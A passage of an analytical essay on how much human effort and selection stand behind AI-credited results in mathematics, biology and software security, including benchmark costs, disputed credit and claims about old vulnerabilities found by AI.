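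Brian's guess of 1–3 months is about 170 to 520 working hours, while METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks at 12 hours. With a curve like METR's and a steepness of 1, the model would have a 2 to 7% chance of solving a task of that length, but it solved this one in one of four attempts. Four attempts are too few to draw much from, and software is a different kind of work. The choice of problem probably matters more, because the benchmark had about fifteen problems in March and the first one AI solves is likely to be one whose difficulty the contributor had overestimated.

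On 31 July, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because, in hindsight, it didn't consider the problem notable enough. Brian had called the solution "exciting" and planned to publish it, as he had predicted. Epoch AI didn't specify which requirement the problem failed, but the conjecture dated from 2019, and even the lowest tier requires problems to be at least ten years old.

Epoch AI had tried to avoid this situation by choosing the lower tier when it was unsure between two, since downgrading a problem after its solution would be disappointing. But in March it had already removed another problem, which also had an AI-generated solution, because a solution would not be publishable by itself. The benchmark's change log doesn't record any removal of an unsolved problem for lack of interest.

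Both decisions may have been correct, but checking solved problems more strictly than unsolved ones would make AI look less successful than it is. Epoch AI could avoid this by reviewing every problem in a tier at the same time. Even if the answer matters little to other mathematicians, 5–10 people had tried the problem and failed, so the removal doesn't change what the solution shows about effort.

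### When someone breaks a record

Some problems on the benchmark require finding a better example than the best one known. Epoch AI marks such a problem as solved as soon as someone breaks the record, although further improvement may be possible. It includes these problems only if people have put significant effort into beating the existing record, and the new record typically hasn't had as much attention. Later models can still try to beat the new record, but by default the result doesn't count officially.

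The hypergraph problem included a target of this kind. For n = 20, mathematicians knew examples with 64 points, and one version of the task required 66. Suppose people spent 2,000 hours trying to get past 64, then an AI system reached 66, and a month later another system reached 67. Someone could say that the second system beat 2,000 hours of human effort, since anyone who failed to reach 66 also failed to reach 67.

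But those people didn't have the new example to work from. Once it is public, someone might reach 67 in an afternoon with a small adjustment, and perhaps nobody has spent an afternoon on it yet. So the effort that matters for judging the second success is mostly the time people have spent trying to improve the new example, which could be close to zero.

Even the first success may be less impressive than it looks. Daniel Litt, who is also on the editorial board, says in Epoch AI's commentary that mathematicians can judge record problems only after seeing whether the model did something new or just scaled up existing ideas or computing power.

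### Sixty-eight conjectures at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI announced in September 2026, fixes the attempts as well as the list of problems. Thomas Bloom, who chose its 68 conjectures, had criticised the use of his whole site as a benchmark because its problems vary so much. A human solution to any of the 68 would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom say that most of them have received a great deal of attention in recent decades, but don't estimate how many people worked on them or for how many hours. The evidence of effort is therefore Bloom's knowledge of the field and the partial results in the literature.

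Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, without internet access but with an offline collection of mathematics papers. A separate program checked that the model had proved the exact statement without adding assumptions or changing a definition.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems, which is too few to estimate its ability precisely. Its true success rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. The four models that solved none were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.

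The cost limit was also hard to enforce because OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices. The researchers metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. They later recalculated every cost and dropped a third solution, to problem 1, because it had cost $405. This correction lowered the score from 4% to 3%.

Epoch AI puts the cost of the run at roughly $20,000, about the price of 68 attempts at $300 each. But the attempts that reached the metered limit actually cost $545 to $572 each, so the run probably cost closer to $37,000.

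### Five solutions for over $220,000

The researchers then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting these and the original run, it solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once:

| Problem | What the solution shows | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums can be denser than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
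| 74 | Graphs that are close enough to being two-colourable never need more than three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from n numbers have at least about √n different prime factors between them | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 occurs for some forbidden graph | 1 of 3 | $617 |

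All attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run at the intended prices. Counting only the successful attempts would make each solution look dozens of times cheaper than it was.

The two solutions in the benchmark run are also unlikely to be luck, because in repeated attempts GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four. All 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems failed, which suggests an average chance of success below about 2% per attempt. Extra spending helped mainly with the few problems that were solved in some attempts but not others, and another $300 attempt at a typical conjecture on the list would probably fail.

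Adamczewski and Bloom's brief descriptions of the five problems fit the idea that past effort is evidence of difficulty. The descriptions include a series of better bounds for problem 1 and proofs of many special cases for problems 548 and 571, but only a bound from 1934 for problem 126 and no earlier progress for problem 74. Problems 126 and 74, which have the least recorded progress, were the ones the model solved every time. However, this pattern comes from only five short summaries, and Bloom chose all five as difficult problems.

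Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and was probably the oldest of his problems still open. The problem is to find how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. Powers of 2 work. For example, {1, 2, 4, 8} has 16 subsets with 16 different sums. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} is slightly better, because its largest member is 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model disproved this by showing that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes if n is large enough.

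Erdős also expected the opposite answer to problem 74. He, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours no matter how close it was to being two-colourable. So two of the five solutions contradicted what Erdős believed, as the unit distance result did. A benchmark that accepts either a proof or a disproof does not reward a model for favouring the popular answer.

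Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, has a surprisingly short proof. A *tree* is a connected network with no loops. The conjecture says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. The proof counts the same quantity in two ways:

- Put the n points in some order and count how many are joined to the first one. Over all n! possible orders, these counts add up to 2m × (n − 1)!, where m is the number of edges.
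- If the graph doesn't contain a particular tree with k points, an argument by induction shows that the total is at most (k − 2) × n!.
- It follows that m is at most (k − 2)n/2, so any graph with more edges must contain the tree.

Mathematicians had proved many special cases over more than sixty years, and a collection of Erdős's graph problems called the conjecture "one of the most tantalizing" in its area. As with problem 1196, a short proof by another route was still possible despite that work. The model found this proof in only one of three attempts, so a person might also have needed to try many ideas to find it.

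Bloom considers the solution to problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and says mathematicians will need time to work out how it relates to their earlier results. The model produced three proofs for problem 126 that he believes are distinct, all fairly short and using elementary methods.

### Why the score may understate ability

As in Tsoukalas and colleagues' study, a correct argument counts as a failure if the model can't express it in Lean. The 18-page unit distance proof takes 1.2 million lines in Lean. A budget of $300 would allow a fortieth of a cent per line, so a model that found the 18-page version at once would probably still have scored zero. Bloom writes in Epoch AI's commentary that in many areas, formalising an argument is much harder than finding an intuitive path that seems to work. This is one reason FrontierMath: Open Problems uses checkable answers instead of Lean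 proofs.

The effect probably varies by field. An elementary argument like the one for problem 126 needs little from Lean's library, while a proof that relies on an advanced theorem may require the model to prove that theorem in Lean first. The models may therefore have solved these five problems partly because their proofs are easy to formalise. Testing this would require asking the same models for ordinary written proofs and paying specialists to referee them, as First Proof does.

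The benchmark also gives no credit for partial progress. Adamczewski and Bloom note that mathematicians would often accept a proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem as the final result on that conjecture for now, but the benchmark would record a failure.

The 3% is close to the 2.5% for Tsoukalas and colleagues' 353 statements only by coincidence. They attempted every statement available, while Bloom chose his problems for their difficulty and usually took the hardest version when a question had several.

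A better comparison uses Bloom's own rough estimate, reported by Epoch AI, that AI had solved 3–5 Erdős problems of this calibre before August 2026. With 68 still open, AI had solved about 4 to 7% of the combined 71–73 problems. Nobody knows how many attempts this took, and the percentage leaves out problems that people solved in the same period. Still, the famous successes were few compared with the similar problems that remained unsolved despite everyone's attempts.

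### After the October release

By 29 October, 17 solutions were on record, and Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page attributes many of them to the manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI's solutions don't count towards any model's score because they weren't produced under the benchmark's fixed budget and conditions.

The list can still provide a rough check on OpenAI's results. Epoch AI's first round of attempts left 63 problems unsolved, and at most 12 of those had been solved by anyone by the end of October. OpenAI's model therefore solved at most 19% of the 63 if it attempted them all, though its success rate could have been higher if it attempted only some. OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty by publishing which of the 68 problems it tried and how much computing it used on each.

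## How much human work stands behind a result credited to AI?

People also contribute work to solutions credited to AI systems. Some of this work comes years before the attempt, and some comes afterwards, when specialists check the answer. If people did the hardest part, the success is weaker evidence of what the system can do.

The human work falls into five stages, and each would show up in a different record:

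| Stage | What people may contribute | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier findings | Theorems, data, software and partial results that the system uses | Citations, search logs, and files or notes given to the system |
| Choice of problem | Picking a question that looks within reach, or repairing its statement | A dated list of the problems considered |
| Guidance during the attempt | Hints, corrections, and decisions to continue or change course | Full transcripts with every prompt, and the hours each person spent |
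| Selection among outputs | Discarding failures and wrong answers | The number of attempts, and the rule for choosing among them |
| Checking and rewriting | Finding gaps, repairing them and making the proof readable | The original output next to the published version, and the hours spent on review |

A result credited to AI can consist entirely of earlier human work. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had located existing solutions in published papers, and Thomas Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

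More often the contributions are mixed. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster insists the key ideas behind the Navier–Stokes blowup belong to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. Citations normally credit earlier ideas, but a model may use a technique from its training data without naming the paper it came from.

Human guidance is easiest to judge from a transcript. For the hypergraph problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in March, Epoch AI published the full chat, so anyone can read what Kevin Barreto and Liam Price typed. Hours are a poor measure of guidance, because a hint that takes a minute to type might save the system months of work. Gowers's measure of difficulty therefore counts the information in a hint rather than the time it takes to give.

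The last two stages often leave the least evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included a disproof of a longstanding conjecture about groups. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi quotes the company as saying that people prepared the manuscripts with help from the same model. OpenAI also put the computing cost at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer, took this to be the cost per problem and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

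### The polynomial for M23

The roots of x² − 2 are √2 and −√2, and any equation with rational coefficients that they satisfy stays true if you swap them. The *Galois group* of a polynomial is the collection of all rearrangements of its roots that keep every such equation true. The inverse Galois problem is the question of whether every finite group is the Galois group of some polynomial with rational coefficients.

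The Mathieu group M23 consists of 10,200,960 rearrangements of 23 objects. It is one of 26 "sporadic" groups, which don't belong to any of the infinite families of simple groups. Between 1984 and 1989, mathematicians solved the other 25 cases, although one solution contained a calculation error that was corrected later. Several attempts at M23 failed, producing polynomials only over number systems larger than the rational numbers.

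The problem was on Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems with checkable answers. Before anyone solved it, Epoch AI estimated on its *Inverse Galois* page that about 100 mathematicians knew the problem well, 5–10 had seriously tried it, and an expert would need 3–12 months to solve it. Epoch AI's staff contributed the problem, so these estimates may be less reliable than those from specialists who had worked on the problems they contributed.

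Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, found a polynomial of degree 23. Their route was as follows:

- The standard approach, the rigidity method, picks three types of element in the group and counts the essentially different ways to generate the group from one element of each type. If there is exactly one way, the theory guarantees a solution over the rational numbers.
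- For M23 there are 86 suitable combinations of types. Thirty give a count of zero and none gives a count of one, so the method fails.
- Huang and colleagues took the combination with the smallest positive count, which is seven. Each of the seven ways corresponds to a curve.
- They calculated the curves to at least 40 digits with BelyiDB, a software package by other mathematicians, and worked out which exact numbers the decimals stood for.
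- One would expect the seven curves to be algebraically tied together, in which case none of them could be defined over the rational numbers. Six are tied together, but the seventh stands alone and gives the polynomial.

Huang and colleagues call the split miraculous and have no conceptual explanation for it. They then proved the result algebraically, so it doesn't depend on the decimals.

Much of the human work is easy to see in the citations. Other people had been developing the rigidity method since the 1970s and published the numerical algorithm in the 2010s. Human guidance is harder to assess. Once someone has decided to calculate those seven curves, the rest is demanding but fairly standard, so the crucial step may have been deciding to continue after the usual method had failed. Huang and colleagues write in their statement on the use of AI that people made the key strategic decisions.

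When Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans on 11 August, it quoted two of the authors. One thought it "would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. The other wrote that some of the most important decisions were clearly mathematical judgements by people. At the time, Epoch AI credited a solution to AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI, so given these remarks, the solution did not qualify.

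The authors' uncertainty is understandable. If a person asks a model for ten ideas, picks the fourth and changes it, and the model then suggests a simpler version, both have contributed to the final idea. Complete, dated transcripts could show who first mentioned the combination with seven curves, but not who would have thought of it alone.

### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

A *Hadamard matrix* is a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. For example, the rows (+, +) and (+, −) agree only in the first place. The number of rows, called the order, must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, and mathematicians conjecture that a matrix exists for every multiple of 4. For about twenty years, 668 was the smallest such order for which nobody had found one.

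On 12 August 2026, Levent Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle posted Hadamard matrices for order 668 and for the eleven other orders below 2,000 for which none was known. Checking them takes about twenty lines of code, and Nechita (2026) describes in *New Hadamard matrices* how he did it on his phone.

The post contained the matrices but didn't explain how the team had found them. The only indication of who did what was Alpöge's remark that he had "weekend fun" with the two colleagues "and of course claude". Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI on the same day. It called the decision provisional and said it would change the label if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to the core ideas. Nechita introduced the same result with the words "humans have found a Hadamard matrix of order 668".

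Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues worked backwards from the matrices in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (2026). All twelve use the Goethals–Seidel array, a known design that combines four smaller blocks. For order 668, each block has 166 rows, and its first row determines all the others. A border of four rows and four columns completes the matrix (4 × 166 + 4 = 668). The search therefore had to find 664 signs instead of 446,224, which still left about 10²⁰⁰ possibilities.

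Egan and colleagues found signs that the searches at five of the other orders were deliberately restricted. The rows that generate these matrices have unusually even frequency spectra, meaning that no repeating pattern in the plus and minus signs is much stronger than the others. They estimate that fewer than one in 10¹⁷ comparable solutions would have spectra this even by chance, so the team that found the matrices probably searched only among rows of this kind. Egan and colleagues found no such restriction at order 668, so it is less clear how that search succeeded.

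This kind of analysis can recover part of the search method, but it can't show whether Claude or one of the three people thought of it. That matters because the Goethals–Seidel array was already in the literature, and the main new contribution may be the search.

Later work suggests that specialists could make good use of the construction. By October, Egan and colleagues, along with other researchers, had found matrices for 38 more orders up to 10,000, three of them using the type of construction used for order 668. Earlier researchers had noted a different route to 668 through Turyn-type sequences. This route would require a set of length 56, but people had found them only up to length 46. If most of the human effort went into that route, people may have put little effective effort into the one that succeeded.

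### The "human + AI" label

The two labels Epoch AI gave in August depended heavily on what the solvers chose to disclose. Epoch AI credited humans with the M23 result, after the team published its method and described its own role, but credited AI with the Hadamard result, for which the team published only the answer and a friendly mention of Claude. Assigning credit this way gives a team that wants its result to count as an AI success a reason to say little. Epoch AI reduced the problem by calling the Hadamard decision provisional, but "undetermined" would have been more accurate until the team explained its method.

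On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It said that several solutions had come from people who actively directed AI over many rounds and probably would not have succeeded without it. Epoch had previously counted all of these as human solutions.

M23 now has the new "human + AI" label. Epoch AI has recorded no change to its provisional decision to credit the Hadamard problem to AI. If the team later describes substantial human direction, the new label would fit that problem too.

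The new label describes M23 better than "solved by humans" did, but it also affects any count of AI successes. Epoch AI suggests treating "human + AI" as AI when an analysis allows only two categories. M23 would then count as a human solution in August and an AI solution in October, although the evidence about who did what had not changed. Anyone who plots the number of AI solutions over time should apply the later rule to earlier problems too.

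The label also covers very different kinds of help. It could apply both to a model that wrote code for a plan devised by people and to a model that found the main idea after a person told it to keep trying. A separate entry for each of the five stages would be more informative. For M23, the entries would show that people supplied the theory and the software and made important decisions. For the Hadamard matrix, the entry for guidance would be blank.

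### A hypothesis in two days

In biology, people often do most of the work before and after an AI system contributes, because someone has to run the experiments. In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. One of its best-known tests involved José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London whose group had spent years working out how certain genetic parasites spread among many species of bacteria.

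These parasites are stretches of DNA that can build their own protein shells but not the tails they need to enter a cell. They take tails from viruses that infect bacteria, and the tail determines which species they can enter. Penadés's group had discovered that the shells can pick up tails from different viruses, which lets the parasites reach new species. The group had not yet published this when it asked the co-scientist the question. Two days later, the system ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses.

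The group had given the system a short document with the question and some background. New Scientist reported in 2025 that this material included a 2023 paper by the group. The paper's title already states that these parasites steal tails from viruses to spread. In 2023, the researchers assumed that a parasite could take tails only from a virus in the same cell, but they later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The co-scientist therefore had to drop or overlook that one assumption. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published separately and the system had put them together.

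The claim "two days instead of years" compares different tasks. The group's years included finding the parasites, making the 2023 discovery and running the experiments that confirmed the final explanation. The system started with the parasites and the 2023 discovery, and did not run the confirming experiments. A better comparison is with the time the researchers lost because of their mistaken assumption, which could be a large part of the total but not all of it. The people who wrote the document also knew the answer, so they may have unintentionally included the right background and left out distractions.

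Measuring a human baseline would take few resources in this case. Someone could give the same document to twenty microbiologists who had not heard the result and allow each two days. If fifteen put the right explanation near the top of their lists, the background information would account for most of the system's success. If none did, the system's answer would be impressive even though it had access to the 2023 paper.

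### The enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

Both accounts could be true. "Helped discover" doesn't exclude other contributors, and a system can draw a new conclusion from findings that people gave it. But if the Copenhagen group's findings informed the work Anthropic announced, the first of the five stages involved much more human effort than the announcement suggests. Otherwise, Claude may have reached similar conclusions independently.

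Dated records could help distinguish these possibilities. The group could show what it told Claude and when, and Anthropic could show what information the model had during the successful work and whether the group's conversations had entered its training data. Laboratory notebooks would show which conclusions the group had reached by then.

The four years of study could represent very different amounts of effort. Five people working on the system full time would have put in 20 researcher-years, while one person spending a tenth of their time on it as a side project would have put in 0.4.

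### "Research years saved"

Some claims about AI put a number on the human work that a system replaced. The best-known concerns AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The company says that AlphaFold may have saved hundreds of millions of years of research time. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has spoken of a billion years of PhD time. The calculation is:

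200 million predicted structures × about 5 years for each = 1 billion years

The five years come from the rule of thumb that a student could spend an entire PhD determining the structure of one protein in the laboratory. That was true for some difficult proteins, but many structures took far less time, especially when someone had already solved a similar one.

The larger error is to multiply five years per structure by all 200 million predictions. The resulting billion years of work would occupy the world's roughly nine million full-time researchers for more than a century, and nobody would have started such a project. Because each structure took so long, researchers chose the proteins they most needed, and they had determined only about 200,000 structures in the fifty years before AlphaFold's predictions covered nearly every known protein.

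The effort saved is the work that people would have done without the system and no longer had to do:

years saved = structures people would otherwise have determined × years for each

If AlphaFold made 5,000 laboratory projects a year unnecessary, and each would have taken one researcher a year, it would save 25,000 researcher-years over five years. Both inputs are guesses. That would be an enormous saving, but a billion researcher-years is 40,000 times as much.

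Most of AlphaFold's other benefits come from proteins that nobody would have studied at the old cost. A biologist can now look up a structure in a minute and test an idea that would never have justified a year in the laboratory. This is valuable, but it isn't saved labour. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated research effort by dividing spending by wages, at least started from money that firms had actually spent.

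The multiplication also leaves out the human work that went into AlphaFold. Google DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that people had determined by experiment. At five years each, those structures would represent 850,000 researcher-years. Anyone who applies the rule of thumb to AlphaFold's output should also report this figure for its training data.

Estimates of the time AI saves in mathematics can be too high if they count work that experts would not have done. If an expert would have needed six months for each of 372 results, the developer of an AI system that produced them could claim that it saved 186 researcher-years. But experts would probably have worked on only some of those questions, and perhaps on none of the obscure ones.

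### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI disclosed more about the 722 manuscripts it published on 6 October 2026 than about its ten results in August. For example, it disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of results, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts are the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. Because OpenAI made this selection after the problems were attempted, the unpublished results may include correct solutions it found uninteresting, as well as wrong answers and failed attempts. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many there were of each.

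OpenAI said that each result used, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each of the 4,000 attempts used that much, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family. The true figure could be higher, since a failed attempt may run longer than a successful one.

Most results followed one fixed procedure, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports two exceptions. One is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for certain abelian varieties, and the other concerns where the Riemann zeta function can be zero. People also edited the zeta function paper for readability. Both results are among the most prominent in the collection, and OpenAI's description of the typical manuscript may not apply to them.

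OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If so, people gave the agents almost no guidance during the attempts. But OpenAI did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, and the model is not public. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT says people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

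One line of the prompt is public. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes an instruction to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem is "open". This small piece of human guidance may matter, because on Epoch AI's benchmark in January, some models gave up when they recognised that a problem was open.

Earlier findings are harder to trace. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, fewer than 3% of the total. For the rest, outsiders must compare the proofs with the literature to see what the model built on. Some of the human work may be unpublished. In ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, Buckmaster says it is unclear whether mathematicians who use AI models have unknowingly given them information that helped the models reach solutions first. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest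 results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that he and Alpöge have accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas for its Navier–Stokes proof, which the company denies.

OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. The panel had recommended that companies disclose the model, prompts and computing behind each result. It also asked them to stop testing advanced problems on models that researchers can't use. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) stresses that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs.

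The manuscripts came out before checking was complete. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair proofs. About 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

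Formal checking seems to vary by field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, found seven relevant and said only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Readability is also a problem. Another mathematician told Information Age that if he had received one of the papers as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

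Most of the human work on these results may therefore not have been done yet. If a specialist needed 20 hours to understand and referee the main result of each family, the 372 families would take 7,440 hours, or almost four years of full-time work for one person. More Lean proofs would reduce the time spent looking for errors, but not the rest of this work.

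## Does the age of a software flaw show how hard it was to find?

Claims about AI in computer security often include how long a flaw went unnoticed. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. Its examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, software that many services use to process video. As with an old Erdős problem, age alone does not show that many people had tried and failed.

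A problem's age is even weaker evidence of effort in software than in mathematics, because nobody knew there was a flaw to find. People working on a conjecture are trying to prove or disprove it, but someone reading old network code may only want to add a feature. A thousand programmers could read a faulty line without asking whether an attacker could abuse it, and their reading time would not count as effort spent looking for flaws. However, machines do part of the searching in software and keep logs, which makes that part of the effort easier to measure than in mathematics.

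### Counting the search effort

*Fuzzing* is automated testing that feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. A fuzzer can log how many hours it ran, how many inputs it tried and how often each line of code ran. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty FFmpeg line five million times without catching the flaw. If every run had the same independent chance of exposing the flaw, that chance would almost certainly be below 1 in 1.7 million.

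But the flaw shows only when a counter reaches a value that ordinary video never comes near. The line can therefore run millions of times without testing that case, so the effective effort to find the flaw may have been close to zero. A person or an AI model reading the code could notice the missing limit without producing such a video by chance.

Audits, in which outside specialists review the code, are easy to count but vary in depth. If an auditor spent two 40-hour weeks on the 176,000 lines of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, they would have less than two seconds per line.

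Rewards are another clue to how much effort people put into searching. AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis, reports that curl's reward programme paid over $90,000 for 81 discoveries in seven years, or about $1,100 each. A reward of that size justifies about an hour of searching for someone who values their time at $100 an hour and has a one in ten chance of success. The payments don't show how many hours unsuccessful searchers spent.

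The number of active reviewers matters because it can change quickly. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. More reviewers find a flaw sooner, just as more competitors shorten first-solve times in security competitions. A 25-year-old flaw may have had more scrutiny in its last year than in its first ten years.

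### The flaws Anthropic announced

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, trace the OpenBSD flaw to network code added in 1998, which fits the stated 27 years. The flaw combines two mistakes, one of them usually harmless, and lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The FFmpeg flaw could be dated to 2003, when a programmer made the underlying mistake, or to 2010, when someone reorganised the code and the mistake became a vulnerability. Anthropic used the later date, which makes the flaw 16 years old rather than 23.

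For FFmpeg, there is at least a count of automated runs, and researchers have written papers about how to fuzz such software. For OpenBSD, Anthropic cites the system's reputation but gives no figure for how much anyone had tested this particular code, so the flaw's 27-year age doesn't show how hard people had looked for it.

Anthropic's search worked as follows:

- The model ranked the files in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws.
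- Separate copies of the model each examined a different file, starting with the most promising ones. The prompt essentially asked for a vulnerability, and people gave almost no help after that.
- Another copy checked each report and discarded trivial ones.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several vulnerabilities. If a specialist charges $200 an hour (a guess), the OpenBSD budget would pay for about 100 hours of work. Anthropic didn't report what specialists would have found in that time.

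Anthropic also chose its examples from a large number of findings. Posting as bagder, Stenberg wrote in March 2026 that the average curl vulnerability was eight years old when someone reported it. Suppose flaws in other software also last eight years on average, with the same constant chance of discovery each year. About 3.4% of the flaws in old enough code would then survive for 27 years. Because every flaw in this model is equally hard to find, the oldest of several thousand could be extremely old and still no harder to find than the rest.

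Outsiders could not check most of the findings in April because over 99% of them were still unfixed. Human reviewers had examined 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them.

### OpenSSL and curl

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, has had far more scrutiny than most software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) says that finding even one accepted vulnerability in it is considered rare. Yet OpenSSL's January 2026 release fixed 12, and AISLE says its AI system discovered all of them after starting its search in August 2025. Some of the flaws dated back to 1998. The small number found earlier was evidently a poor guide to how many remained.

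OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* confirms AISLE's credit for one of these flaws but also names a finder from another company. That flaw affects only version 3.4.0 and later, so it was recent. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE founder Stanislav Fort, recounts that Tomas Mraz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, praised the quality of AISLE's reports. Fort has a commercial interest in these results, but OpenSSL's maintainers decided which reports to accept.

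Stenberg (2026), a curl maintainer, reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that other AI tools had led to 200–300 bug fixes before anyone ran Mythos on the code. The Mythos report he received in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one. He concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He also acknowledged that the earlier tools had had more and easier bugs to find, which makes the single flaw weak evidence against Mythos.

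Later searches found much more:

| Date in 2026 | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Mythos | 5 claims, 1 confirmed as low severity |
| June release | Many researchers | 18 flaws fixed, one of them 25 years old |
| 24 August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | Nothing further |
| 24–27 August | AISLE | 29 reports, 6 soon confirmed as low severity |
| 15 September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 high-severity flaw |
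| 5 November | OSS Scanner | 45 claims, 5 confirmed as low severity |

The June figures come from SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, and the August figures from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). The empty results in August were weak evidence that no flaws remained. Three weeks later, a researcher at Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw in curl. The project had published only two others of that severity since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Both AI tools had missed the flaw, unless a change to the code in those three weeks had introduced it.

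In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, as many as the reward programme had paid for in seven years. The counts aren't fully comparable because curl has gradually raised its standard for calling a minor problem a vulnerability. Of the 40 November claims it rejected, 36 were real bugs that it didn't consider security flaws.

Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) suggests using the age of reported vulnerabilities to measure how complete the search has been. If tools had found nearly all the old vulnerabilities, new reports should concern only recent code. In April, the typical age of reported vulnerabilities had not begun to fall. On this view, a 25-year-old flaw is evidence that earlier searches were incomplete, but it doesn't show whether finding the flaw took great skill or a first careful look.

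Duplicate reports could provide an estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another independently finds 15, with five in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If all flaws were equally easy to find, its 15 flaws would also be about a quarter of the total, which would then be about 60. Together the teams found 30, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are more likely to find the easy flaws.

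### Can smaller models find the same flaws?

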